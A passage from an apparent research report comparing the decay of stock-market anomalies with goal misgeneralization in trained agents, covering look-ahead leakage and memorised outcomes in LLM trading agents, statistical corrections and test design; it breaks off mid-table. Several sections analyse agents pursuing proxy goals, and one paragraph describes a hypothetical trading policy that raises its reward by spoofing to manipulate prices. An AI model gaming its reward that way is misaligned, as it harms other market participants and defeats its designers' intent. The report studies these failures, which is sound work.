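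The prediction has to come before the test, however, because every possible behaviour is optimal for some reward. Bumping into walls, for example, is optimal if the reward is for bumping into walls. A researcher who watches an agent fail and then searches for a goal that fits will always find one, much as someone who tries enough trading rules will find one that worked. The prior in the formal definition is meant to prevent this, but nobody has a good way to choose it for a realistic environment. Held-out tests are a better safeguard. Brown and Young's scores predicted choices they had not been fitted to, and the permeable wall ruled out the plausible guess that the coin agent was trying to reach the wall.

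None of this shows that the agent represents a goal internally. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses the term "internally-represented goals" for learned reward models and for less explicit representations that play the same role. The coin agent fits this description poorly, because its critic assigned high value to the wall but its actor ran past it. Langosco and colleagues claim only that the agent appears to optimise a different reward, which is all their experiments support.

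The word "goal" is least useful for the language models that always answered A. Their task had only one step, so they had no chance to reach the same end by another route, and the position of the correct answer in training fully explains their behavior.

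## Language-model trading agents before and after their training cutoff

A language model can trade stocks without any training in trading if a program supplies it with data and turns its answers into orders. Researchers mostly test such agents on past markets. That works for a fixed rule such as Sloan's, which contains no information about later years, but a language model's training data may describe what happened in the months it is tested on. The data can't describe what happened after the model's training cutoff, the date on which they end.

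### From headlines to orders

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, gives an agent $100,000 to invest in 56 large US stocks. After every fifth market close, the cycle is:

1. The program writes a prompt that lists the agent's cash and holdings, the state of the market, and each stock's recent returns, technical indicators and news, with up to three headlines per stock.
2. The model replies with a list of orders, such as putting 8% of the portfolio into one stock and selling half of another holding.
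3. The program fills the orders at the next day's opening price and deducts trading costs.
4. The new holdings go into the next prompt.

Other designs add a memory of past trades, or split the work between several models that act as analyst, trader and risk manager. In Wang's version the model's weights never change, so the policy is what the model learned before its cutoff, applied to the current prompt.

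### How future information gets into a test

Look-ahead leakage occurs when an agent tested on past data receives information from after the time of its simulated decision. Careless timestamping is a common cause. Suppose a company reports strong earnings at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes. A database that matches news to prices by date alone pairs the headline with the 16:00 price, so the simulated agent can buy at a price from before the news.

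Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and sells short after bad. On 2026 data matched by date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when it traded at the next opening price after the headline. The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the market closed.

Retrieved documents can also leak information from after the simulated date. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions restated company accounts, corrected articles, and notes that an agent wrote after a trade and then reads while simulating an earlier date. The list of stocks can reflect hindsight too. Wang's 56 companies are very large today, and holding equal amounts of all of them in 2020 would have earned 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

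Wang's automated check for data leaks replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, replays the agent's recorded orders, and compares the prompts up to that day with the originals. Any difference means that later data had reached the agent. Wang tested the check on 48 planted leaks. It missed 12 when the chosen days were at fixed points in each period, because some leaks affect only the evening of a decision. It caught all 48 when the chosen days were decision days.

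No such check can detect information the model retained from training. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model given company earnings calls from 2019 listed COVID-19 as a risk. Telling the model to ignore later knowledge did not help.

### A feature that works only before the cutoff

Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Recall also varied a lot between models, at 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.06 for a small Llama model.

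A remembered outcome is therefore an extreme case of a spurious feature. The chest tubes in the X-ray example would still help an X-ray model with some patients, but remembered outcomes can't help with any real trade, because every real trade takes place after the cutoff. Testing the agent on more years of data from before the cutoff makes its skill look more reliable without changing how well it can trade afterward.

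A faint memory is enough to distort a test. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaked forecast as a blend of an honest forecast and the true outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and w is the weight on memory. They score forecasts by squared error. The blend shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − w, so the squared error shrinks by (1 − w)², and the share of it that disappears is:

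1 − (1 − w)² = w × (2 − w)

Suppose a forecaster with no memory of the outcome gives a 60% chance to an event that then happens. The squared error is 0.4² = 0.16. If half the weight goes to the remembered outcome (w = 0.5), the forecast rises to 80% and the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.04. The formula implies that leakage inflates scores most on surprising outcomes, where a forecast made without it would have been far off.

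### Five agents in 2021 and 2024

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. The agents traded NASDAQ-100 stocks in the second and third quarters of 2021 and in the second half of 2024. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods (13.8% and 13.4%), but every agent did much worse in the second. Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62%, and total returns by 50% to 72%.

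Li and colleagues attribute the fall to memory and cite two further tests. When three models answered questions about market events from January 2022 to June 2023, their average accuracy ranged from 85% to 93%, depending on the type of question. When the researchers altered the news, prices and indicators given to the agents, between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. This second result is consistent with memorized history, but agents that made little use of their inputs for some other reason would also produce it.

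The drop in performance after the cutoff is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Each period lasted six months, so one agent's annualised Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, and a drop from 2 to 1 could easily occur by chance. All five agents' ratios fell, but the agents shared a model and a market, so their results are not independent.

Conditions for choosing stocks may also have differed between the two periods, even with equal market returns, and the designers may have tuned the agents to the markets of earlier years. The fall in performance can therefore reflect selection bias and changed conditions, as with any anomaly, as well as leakage.

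### Why a drop at the cutoff is ambiguous

Zhang and Stadie show that the ambiguity is general. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. When they split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, which an auditor would normally take as a sign of leakage.

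The likely reason is that a model has more legitimate knowledge of the world near its cutoff, and this knowledge goes stale. Both this knowledge and memorised outcomes depend on the cutoff date. Zhang and Stadie prove that test scores alone can't separate the two, however many questions the test contains.

One solution is a control model whose training ended before any of the questions resolved. In an invented example, the tested model's squared error rises from 0.15 on questions that resolved before its cutoff to 0.21 on those that resolved after it, while the control's error rises from 0.18 to 0.22 on the same questions. The control's training data can't have contained the answers, so its rise of 0.04 measures how much harder the later questions were. The tested model's error rose by 0.06, so the estimated leakage is the remaining 0.02. This method assumes that, without leakage, both models'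 errors would have risen equally. The mined accounting ratios depended on a similar assumption, since they were a fair control for published anomalies only if publication had not affected them too.

The other solution uses only questions close to the cutoff. A model's legitimate knowledge should become outdated gradually, but its memory of outcomes ends at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there suggests leakage. This method requires an accurate cutoff date. Ren and colleagues cite tests in which the real cutoffs of 2026 models came three to six months before the dates their vendors gave.

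### Hiding names and dates

Masking keeps the market period fixed and tries to stop the model from using its memory of that period. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces KTD-Fin, a benchmark built from 300 large Chinese stocks. The agent sees prices and numbers calculated from them, but no news. It trades with real names and dates, with only names hidden, with only dates hidden, or with both hidden. To hide names, the program gives each stock an alias such as "asset_0006" and translates every request and reply so that the agent never sees a real name.

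To test the mask, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify 200 masked stocks and dates. The best model included the right stock among its five guesses only 10.2% of the time, and no model got both the stock and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases.

They ran the full comparison on one model, Step-3.5-Flash, and varied how much information it received. Its median returns over short trading periods were:

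| Information besides its account | Real names and dates | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Stock identifiers only | −0.16% | 0.00% |
| A table of indicators for selected stocks | −3.61% | −3.76% |
| Tools for researching any stock | −2.11% | −1.83% |

The first row is the clearest evidence that the model used its memory. It traded when it had only real names to go on, but kept all its money in cash when those names were replaced with aliases. In explaining its decisions, it called one company a "liquor leader" when it could see the name, though nothing in the price data revealed what the company sold. When it saw aliases, it wrote only about rankings, momentum and volatility.

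But the returns barely changed. Memory affected which trades this model made much more than what it earned. A test of one model trading on prices alone can't show whether the same is true of agents that read news. Masking also hides things any investor knew at the time, such as what a company makes, though that knowledge isn't always helpful. Ren and colleagues report that when Glasserman and Lin removed company names from headlines, GPT-3.5's judgments of the headlines produced better returns, apparently because its general impression of each company had been a distraction.

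Wang found a similarly small effect in 43 pairs of runs with and without real names. Returns were 1.3 percentage points higher with names, mainly because the agents put more money into the market. GPT-5.6 Luna remembered 2022 well, but its forecasts for individual stocks were no better when the stocks were named. A model can remember what happened without using it to trade, so high scores on a memory test don't show how much leakage has inflated its trading results.

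### Tasks where leakage looks modest

A more direct remedy is to train models only on text published before the period they forecast. Ren and colleagues describe two such projects, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT-Instruct, which trained a separate model for each year. In the ChronoBERT study, leakage had only a modest effect on news-based forecasts of next-day returns. A long-short strategy based on ChronoGPT-Instruct had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. At least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability was therefore genuine. The rest is an upper limit on leakage, because the unrestricted models may also have been better at interpreting text.

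Zhang and Stadie tested five models that had scored better before their training cutoffs than after, and found no significant leakage in any of them at the cutoffs they examined. Their method could have missed small effects, and the models answered forecasting questions rather than making trades.

The results need not conflict with the large falls in *Profit Mirage*. A model has probably read many accounts of Nvidia's rise in 2023 and few of how a minor headline moved a share price on a single day, so leakage may be greater in tests that reward long-lasting trends. The 51% to 62% falls are still a poor estimate of leakage in general, because many other things changed between 2021 and 2024.

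### Market exposure and skill

An agent with no leaked information can still look skilful because the market rose. Wang separates the two by regressing each agent's daily returns on four broad movements that anyone could have bought cheaply:

return above cash = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + noise

The b's measure the agent's exposure to the whole market, small companies, growth stocks and recent winners. Alpha is again the part of the return that these exposures don't explain, but there are now four of them instead of one.

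Wang ran six models through the market's crash and rebound in 2020, its decline in 2022 and its rise in 2026. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, exposures made up 78% of the total when the components of the return were summed by absolute value.

The alpha of a single run has a standard error of about 7% a year, so moderate skill could not be detected from one run. The average over all runs and the individual trades are more informative. Wang compared each trade with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector on the same day. The agents ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected without skill, and very good runs were no more common than very bad ones.

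The agents' timing was poor as well. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at the bottom in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. In 2022 every model lost less than the market on average, but only because it held so much cash.

The news didn't help the models either. The five that traded regularly all favoured stocks with positive news, but Wang's news score had a correlation of 0.004 with returns over the next five days. When Wang removed the headlines from two models' prompts, or swapped them between companies, their returns did not change measurably. The six models were small to mid-sized and had only public information, so the result doesn't rule out skill in larger models or in agents with better data.

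Zhu and colleagues found much the same among ten larger models in China. With names and dates hidden, five of the ten earned more than the market index between January 2024 and April 2026. The split looks different. Four of the agents had these returns, in percentage points:

| Agent's model | Total | Stock selection | Style | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.3 | −0.7 | 29.2 | 41.8 |
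| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8 | 0.2 | 16.6 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.9 | −14.9 | 11.8 | 40.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | 22.0 | 32.1 |

Style covers traits such as momentum and volatility. Nine of the ten agents lost money through their choice of stocks, and the tenth roughly broke even. The four with the worst results from stock selection also traded far more than the others. Ranking the agents by total return would have put Qwen3.6-Plus first and suggested a skill that the split doesn't show.

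### Charging an agent for its attempts

Some agents search for trading rules instead of choosing trades one by one. This brings back selection bias on a larger scale, because an agent can test a hundred strategies before anyone sees a result. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, proposes that the software record every strategy the agent tests and require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

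The correction, called the deflated Sharpe ratio, comes from earlier work by Bailey and López de Prado. It first estimates how high the best Sharpe ratio would be if every strategy were worthless:

threshold = √V × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

N is the number of trials and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. The constants are γ ≈ 0.577 and e ≈ 2.718, and z(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The next step is to calculate the probability that the winner's true Sharpe ratio exceeds the threshold. Gencay requires a probability of 95%.

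In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 proposed strategies for US stocks using data from 2017 to 2021, and the record reached 102 trials. The best strategy bet against recent price moves, taking trading volume into account, and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69. Over five years that implies a t-statistic of 3.8, which would impress most readers. But for N = 102 the bracket in the formula is 2.54, and the trials' Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48, so the threshold was 1.21. Leaving out a small adjustment for skewed and fat-tailed returns, the rest of the calculation is:

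(1.69 − 1.21) × √5 = 1.07

A standard normal variable falls below 1.07 with a probability of 0.86, so the strategy failed. From 2022 to 2025, a period the agent had not seen, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18. It gained 4.7% over those four years, while an equal mix of the stocks gained 40.8%.

A search with a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, also produced no strategy that passed the correction. Five shorter GPT-4.1 searches each found a strategy that later made money, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but holding the market would have done about as well, and none of the five strategies passed the correction.

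The correction does not protect against leakage. Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7, and it passed with a probability of 1.00 because luck could not plausibly explain a ratio that high.

The right value of N is also debatable. The 99 valid strategies that GPT-4.1 proposed used only 22 combinations of inputs, so they were not 99 independent attempts, and counting all of them may set the hurdle too high. But the model's training text described strategies that had survived other people's searches, and a count of the model's own trials omits those searches, so it may set the hurdle too low.

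### What 18 studies reported

Few published studies contain enough information for such corrections. Xu and colleagues checked 18 papers on trading agents for six threats to their results. No paper fully met their criteria for the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of stocks, trading costs, or the selection of settings and repetition of runs. The sixth criterion required separate results for at least two kinds of market period. Four papers met it according to the review's text, but six did according to its table.

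Eleven of the 16 papers to which the memory criterion applied gave no relevant information. FinMem, a well-known agent, used the risk setting that had earned the most during the test. Of ten papers with real market prices and complete dates, eight had no continuous test of a year or longer.

Xu and colleagues chose the papers by hand, so their counts don't estimate how common these gaps are across the field. They also judged only what the papers reported, and a missing disclosure doesn't prove that a result is wrong. Still, the missing disclosures mean that readers of these papers usually can't tell leakage, luck and market exposure apart.

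### Live trading

Agents trading live can't rely on memory of the outcome, because nobody has written about it yet. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report the largest record of such trading in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. Their company ran two groups of agents. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16.2% finished with a profit, and the median account lost about half its value. The conditions were harsh, since each trade cost 2.3% and the rules periodically eliminated the weakest token.

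The second group traded from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. Over four days in August, its agents made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. The agent group lost money even before fees.

Other live results are mixed. Ren and colleagues cite DeepFund, a test in which one of nine models made money over 24 trading days, though the S&P 500 fell 6.9% in that time. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a contest in trading US stocks with simulated money, where models that could explain financial concepts often failed to use them to trade profitably.

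*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated account gained 34.5% from March to August 2026, while an S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. The account also had a larger fall than the fund during that period. However, it ran on fixed fallback rules, and the paper compared the language-model versions only in replays of past data, so the account's gain is weak evidence about a language model's judgment.

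Following instructions seems to be easier for these agents than finding good trades. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) studied four of their own company's cryptocurrency agents over six and a half months. The agents, including the one that lost money overall, kept 97.5% of their losses within limits declared in advance. The average gain was 0.05% per trade after fees, but most of the trades were simulated, and the researchers don't claim a lasting advantage. In Wang's tests, one instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets cut the average share of GPT-5.6 Luna's portfolio held in stocks by 30 percentage points without improving its choice of stocks.

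All these records are short, and having thousands of accounts doesn't make up for that when they trade the same few assets in the same three weeks. Agents that share a model may also act together. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents in Barton and colleagues' first group bought the same token within an hour. Testing one agent on past prices doesn't measure how the price changes when 1,500 others place the same order.

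## How far the comparison between anomalies and agents holds

Anomalies and trained policies both come from a search through past results, and anomalies have tended to do worse afterwards. It is tempting to conclude that trained policies will do worse too. The argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers find anomalies by searching past data for high returns.
2. Training finds policies by searching for behaviour that earned high reward.
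3. Anomalies lose about half of their return outside the original sample.
4. We should therefore expect trained policies to fail outside training.

The premises are roughly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. It also requires that the search caused the loss, or that whatever else caused it affects agents too.

### How much of the loss comes from searching

In markets, searching explains only a small part of the loss. Chen and Zimmermann attributed about 12 of the 50 percentage points lost to selection bias. More searching also doesn't necessarily make the loss worse. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann searched almost ten times as many accounting ratios as ticker-letter portfolios, yet only the ratios kept any of their return, because ticker letters contain no real signal.

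Each year, the same study ranked the ratios by their returns over the previous 30 years and tracked them for the next year. In the fifth of ratios with the most negative returns, which an investor would trade in reverse, the return shrank by 17% when all stocks had equal weight and by 57% when larger firms had more weight. The rate of decay therefore varies widely even within one search of one set of accounts.

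Training searches far more possibilities than any finance researcher does, because it adjusts millions of weights, but it usually also has far more data. Luck is a poor explanation for the coin agent's failure, because the agent trained on 100,000 levels and Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they repeated the training from different random starting points.

Luck also explains little of the loss in image classification. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes work by Recht and colleagues, who collected new test images for two standard datasets and tried to copy the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one dataset and 11% to 14% on the other. Differences between the old and new images explained most of the drop, even though researchers had reused the old test images for years and could have overfit to them. The lack of substantial overfitting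 on Kaggle fits this explanation because the new test data there came from the same distribution as the old, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out.

A better version of the argument doesn't depend on luck. If two rules gave equally good results on all the available data, the data can't show which will do better in new conditions. This applies to both policies and anomalies. But the argument shows only that a chosen rule can fail, not how often it will.

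### Competition for the same profit

One objection to the comparison is that anomalies decay because traders compete for the same profit, while most agents don't face that kind of competition. Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz (2020), in *Can Machines “Learn” Finance?*, argue that this competition keeps the predictable part of returns small. A robot that stacks boxes doesn't have this problem, because its task doesn't get harder once it has learned to lift them.

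The objection is sound for agents like this robot. We can't adjust the 50% figure for them by subtracting the effect of competition, because researchers disagree about how large that effect is. The robot may still fail for other reasons, such as a change in packaging.

Some trained systems do face opponents. The framework of Perdomo and colleagues covers strategic classification, in which people change their behaviour to get a better result from a classifier. Suppose a spam filter catches 98% of the spam now in circulation. If spammers notice which messages get through and all start copying them, the filter's success rate could fall towards zero even though the filter hasn't changed. Software that detects network break-ins has the same problem.

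The market figures may be too optimistic for these systems. Investors have little reason to put more money into an anomaly once it no longer covers their costs, so competition tends to stop when the profit is gone. Spammers, by contrast, benefit from every extra message that gets through.

A spam filter, on the other hand, can recover, because reworded spam is still spam and a retrained filter can learn to catch it. Retraining a trading strategy cannot bring back the profit from a mispricing that traders have already corrected. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a retrained model changes its environment again and soon needs more retraining. We should therefore expect the filter's accuracy to drop and recover repeatedly, rather than show the lasting decline seen in anomalies.

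### A rule with no goal

An anomaly is also just a formula. The accruals rule ranks firms the same way whatever happens to its returns, and it has no skills that could survive in a new situation. We therefore can't learn from its decay whether a trained agent would become incompetent or competently pursue the wrong goal. Evidence on that has to come from experiments on agents.

The best reply is to compare the agent with a whole investment firm. A firm seeks profit, watches its results and can replace a rule that stops working. If a rule fails, the firm was wrong about how to make money, but its goal is still profit. On this comparison, the decay of anomalies is a reason to doubt what an agent has learned about the world, but much weaker evidence that the agent will have the wrong goal.

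### More varied training

Engineers can often create more training data, whereas investors have to wait for it. Israel and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car: if it doesn't drive well enough yet, its developers can drive it another 100,000 miles. More stocks are a poor substitute for more years, because stocks move together. For *N* equally volatile portfolios with an average correlation of ρ, the average return is only as informative as that of a smaller number of independent portfolios:

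equivalent number = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ]

Israel and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.71 among 100 widely studied US stock portfolios, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4 independent portfolios (100 / (1 + 99 × 0.71)). Long-short returns are much less correlated, so by the same formula McLean and Pontiff's 97 anomalies are equivalent to about 23 independent ones. A game generator, by contrast, can produce 100,000 independent levels in an afternoon.

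This is a strong reason to expect lower failure rates in agents, but only if the extra data vary in the right way. The coin agent's 100,000 levels didn't help it learn the right goal, because the coin was always in the same place. Designers have to know which feature to vary or use a method that searches for levels that reveal a wrong goal, such as the regret-based training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. That method can find such levels only if the simulator can produce them.

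Training on more varied tasks could even strengthen some wrong goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that a wider range of tasks would remove many accidental links between reward and other features, but perhaps not all. Many real tasks require resources, for example, so training on more of them might keep rewarding an agent for acquiring resources. If this conjecture is right, adding more ordinary tasks would not remove the link between reward and acquiring resources.

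### Lost profit and actual harm

When an anomaly fails, investors usually just earn less. A capable agent with the wrong goal could do active damage, and a decay rate doesn't measure that damage. For example, a delivery robot that completes half as many deliveries as before may be idle the rest of the time, or it may be leaving parcels in the road.

Someone who judges a strategy by its decay rate can even count harm as success. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* imagines a policy that earns its reward by making money on the stock market and learns to manipulate prices. It might mislead other traders about demand by spoofing, which means placing orders and cancelling them before they are filled. Its returns would go up, but under this report's definitions the cause would be a badly specified reward, since the policy would score highly on what its designers chose to measure.

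The objection is correct that market losses are a poor guide to the harm agents could do. But that harm depends on the actions available to an agent as well as its skill. The coin agent can only miss out on points. In Wang's main experiments, the agents could not sell short, and each started with $100,000 of simulated money. An equally skilled agent that was allowed to borrow could lose far more.

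Investment strategies can also lose money. *AlphaZeroBeta* (Belyakov, 2026) cites August 2007, when many funds reduced similar positions at the same time. Their portfolios were supposed to be insulated from general market movements but lost heavily as each fund's sales moved prices against the others.

### Three failures that look alike

A low return can have very different causes, as three hypothetical cases show.

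In the first case, a fund's agent has learned to find underpriced stocks, but the opportunity to profit from them has disappeared because so many other funds now buy the same ones. The agent is still seeking profit, as intended, so this isn't goal misgeneralization. It also still recognises the same stocks as before, so it hasn't obviously lost its competence.

Regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earned, helps show whether the agent is also at fault. Suppose its trades now earn 10 basis points a month before costs of 15. If the best alternative is to hold cash and earn nothing extra, the agent's regret is only 5. If it could have found another strategy that earns 40 after costs, its regret is 45, and its failure to adapt starts to look like a lack of capability.

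In another fund, the designers want an agent to choose good stocks, but they reward it for its total return during years when the market rises 12%. An agent that holds the market earns 12%. One that keeps half its money in cash but adds two percentage points through good stock choices earns about 8%. Training therefore favours holding the market.

In later rising years, this agent would keep scoring highly without choosing stocks well, so its reward is badly specified. If the market then fell and the agent kept skilfully rebuilding its market exposure, it would score badly even under that reward. This would also be goal misgeneralization, because the agent would be pursuing a proxy for high returns, which is holding the market. Adding falling years to the training data might teach the agent when to hold cash, but it would not teach it to choose stocks.

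Rewarding only the return above the market index doesn't solve the problem. The index return is the same whatever the agent does, so subtracting it doesn't change which portfolio earns the most. When the market rises by 12%, a portfolio that moves 20% more than the market beats it by 2.4 percentage points without any skill in choosing stocks.

Belyakov's experiments fit this explanation. He trained agents on three years of data at a time and tested them on later periods between 2014 and 2024, in seven stock markets. The reward was the return above the index, adjusted for volatility and trading costs. The agents' returns had correlations of 0.42 to 0.61 with the index. When he added a penalty for this correlation, the correlations fell to between −0.02 and 0.15, and the Sharpe ratio was higher in every market. The performance figures need some caution because he reports that the S&P 500 fell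 by as much as 67% from a peak during those years, about twice the true figure.

Wang's language-model agents are not an example of this failure. They received no training on returns, and on average they kept 43% to 56% of their money out of stocks, depending on the period.

The last case is a value rule that keeps buying firms that look cheap relative to book value after book value has stopped measuring what it used to. The rule is still followed exactly, but it fails because book value no longer relates to later returns in the same way. Goal misgeneralization requires that a goal explain the behaviour better than a fixed rule does. The fixed rule fully explains the behaviour here, so this case is not goal misgeneralization.

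A trained agent that buys the same firms would be harder to classify. Its designers could test this by removing the ratio of book value to price from its data. If the agent worked out the ratio from company accounts and kept buying the same firms, that would be evidence that it had adopted the goal of buying firms that are cheap relative to book value. If its choices became random, it had probably just learned to respond to the ratio.

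### What carries over to agents

The kinds of cause carry over. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four ways in which a measure can stop tracking what people want once they optimise for it, and apply them to both public policy and machine learning:

- **Noise:** choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest problem to correct, with Bayesian methods like the shrinkage rule.
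- **Extremes:** the relation may differ outside the range in which people observed it. For example, a wind gauge may give readings that are too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
- **Intervention:** acting on a relation can change it. Many windmills in one place slow the wind, much as many investors in one anomaly reduce its return.
- **Opponents:** other people may exploit the measure. In a story about colonial India, a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them.

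The list leaves out changes that would happen even if nobody were optimising anything, such as a new accounting rule. These changes affect agents as well as investors.

The designs that finance researchers use to separate causes also apply to agents. Suppose a spam filter's success rate falls from 95% to 70% in the year after its release. A second filter, which also started at 95% but which the designers never released, falls only to 85% on the same later messages. Changed conditions explain about 10 points of the first filter's fall, and the spammers' response to its release explains about 15. The unreleased filter plays the same role as the unpublished accounting ratios and has the same weakness. Tricks that defeat the released filter may also defeat the unreleased one, in which case the comparison understates the spammers' response.

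Agent researchers can go further than market researchers because they can repeat the training with one thing changed. Langosco and colleagues could retrain the coin agent with the coin in different places, but nobody can repeat the market history of the 1990s without the journal articles about anomalies.

The rates measured for anomalies do not apply to agents, because the 50% loss combines luck, competition and cheaper trading in proportions specific to stock markets over a few decades. Rates also differ between agents, since the coin game and the simpler grid games needed different shares of altered training levels. To predict how a new agent will behave, it is better to start from the record of similar agents with known training histories, as Brown and Young did for their mazes.

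## What makes an out-of-distribution test convincing

Failure rates from markets don't apply to a new agent, so its developers have to test it in new conditions. Depending on the test, a pass can be strong evidence that the agent will work in such conditions, or no evidence at all. The coin agent would have kept passing tests on new levels from the generator used in training, because those levels always had the coin at the far end.

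### The likelihood ratio

How convincing a good result is depends on how likely it would have been if the strategy were unsound. To work this out, we have to name a rival explanation, such as luck, leaked data or a particular proxy goal. The likelihood ratio is then:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the strategy is sound / probability of the result if the rival explanation is true

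The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the two explanations start out equally likely and there are no others, a ratio of 20 gives a 95% chance that the strategy is sound.

On a level with the coin at the far end, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that just runs right might each reach it 98% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a success is then 0.98 / 0.98 = 1, and it stays at 1 even after ten thousand successes. Such a test measures how well the agent jumps but can't show which goal it learned. Now suppose the designers move the coin, and a coin-seeker reaches it in 90% of the new levels while a right-runner reaches it by chance in 30%. Each success then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of coin-seeking, so successes in five independent levels have a combined ratio of 3^5 = 243.

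The ratio of 243 applies to only one rival explanation. If the coin was the only yellow object in those levels, the ratio against "the agent seeks anything yellow" is still 1. A test therefore has a separate ratio for each rival explanation, and a single pass mark doesn't show how they differ.

If a trading record has normally distributed returns and their average is exactly what the designer predicted, the ratio against luck, meaning a true mean of zero, is e^(t²/2), where t is the t-statistic. Five good years of the invented strategy, with its Sharpe ratio of 0.69, give a t-statistic of about 1.5 and a ratio of 3.3. A t-statistic of 2, the usual threshold, gives at most 7.4, and a t-statistic of 3 gives 90.

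A result can be strong evidence against luck and still count against the strategy. Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's returns, and its Sharpe ratio was 51.5 in the held-out years, higher than in the years used for the search. Luck could hardly produce a Sharpe ratio that high, and neither could a legitimate strategy, but a leak easily could. The likelihood ratio for a legitimate strategy over a leak is therefore close to zero.

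### What each design can rule out

Each of the common designs is useful against some rivals and has a ratio near 1 against others:

| Design | What a good result can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Later data | Luck in the original sample, if the later record is long enough | Regimes that have not yet arrived; a language model's memory, if the data precede its cutoff |
| Earlier data | Luck in the original sample | The response of traders who learn of the strategy; changes since the early period |
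| Other places | Luck or conditions peculiar to the first market | Luck shared between markets; later worldwide changes |
| Unpublished controls | Shared changes as the whole cause of a fall, if the controls keep their returns | Effects of publication that spread to the controls |
| Randomised proxy | The proxy goal that the designers varied | Every proxy they did not vary |
| Masked identity | Recall triggered by names and dates | Leaks in the data themselves; recall triggered by other clues |
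| Live trial | Memorised outcomes and other leaks from the future | Luck, if the trial is short; favourable conditions at launch; the effect of trading on a larger scale |

Momentum's returns from 1866 to 1926 make luck an unlikely explanation for its modern record. But those returns would have been just as good whether or not traders were going to compete away momentum's profits a century later, so they have a likelihood ratio of 1 and aren't evidence either way on that question.

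Only the randomised proxy requires control over the environment, which agent developers often have and investors do not.

A live trial removes the leaks that ruin tests on past data, but it is usually too short to be final proof. The 1,726 marketed strategies that Liu studied had an average backtest of 13.7 years and an average live record of 5.6. Suppose one of them claims a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and achieves exactly that over 5.6 years. That result is only about twice as likely if the claim is true as if the strategy is worthless.

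Researchers can multiply the ratios from several designs only if the designs test the same rival hypothesis and have independent errors. The errors of a test on foreign data from the same years as the original sample are only partly independent.

### How long a trading record has to be

Market tests also have to detect partial failures. Suppose that a strategy's Sharpe ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over T years is about 1/√T, so the expected t-statistic for the fall is:

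t = (0.5 − 0.25) × √T

For the expected t-statistic to equal 2, √T must be 8, so the test takes 64 years. For an 80% chance that the actual t-statistic exceeds 2, the expected value must be about 2.84, which takes 129 years.

The calculation assumes that returns are independent, volatility is constant and the original Sharpe ratio is known exactly. The last assumption is optimistic, because with an original record of only 27 years, the expected t-statistic would be at most 0.25 × √27 = 1.3.

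Testing many strategies together is much faster. The 97 portfolios of McLean and Pontiff are equivalent to about 23 independent ones, which cuts the 64 years to about two years and nine months. McLean and Pontiff also cite a collection of 60 portfolios with an average correlation of 0.09, which would be much less informative:

| Collection | Equivalent independent strategies | Years until the expected t is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of exceeding 2 |
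|---|---|---|---|
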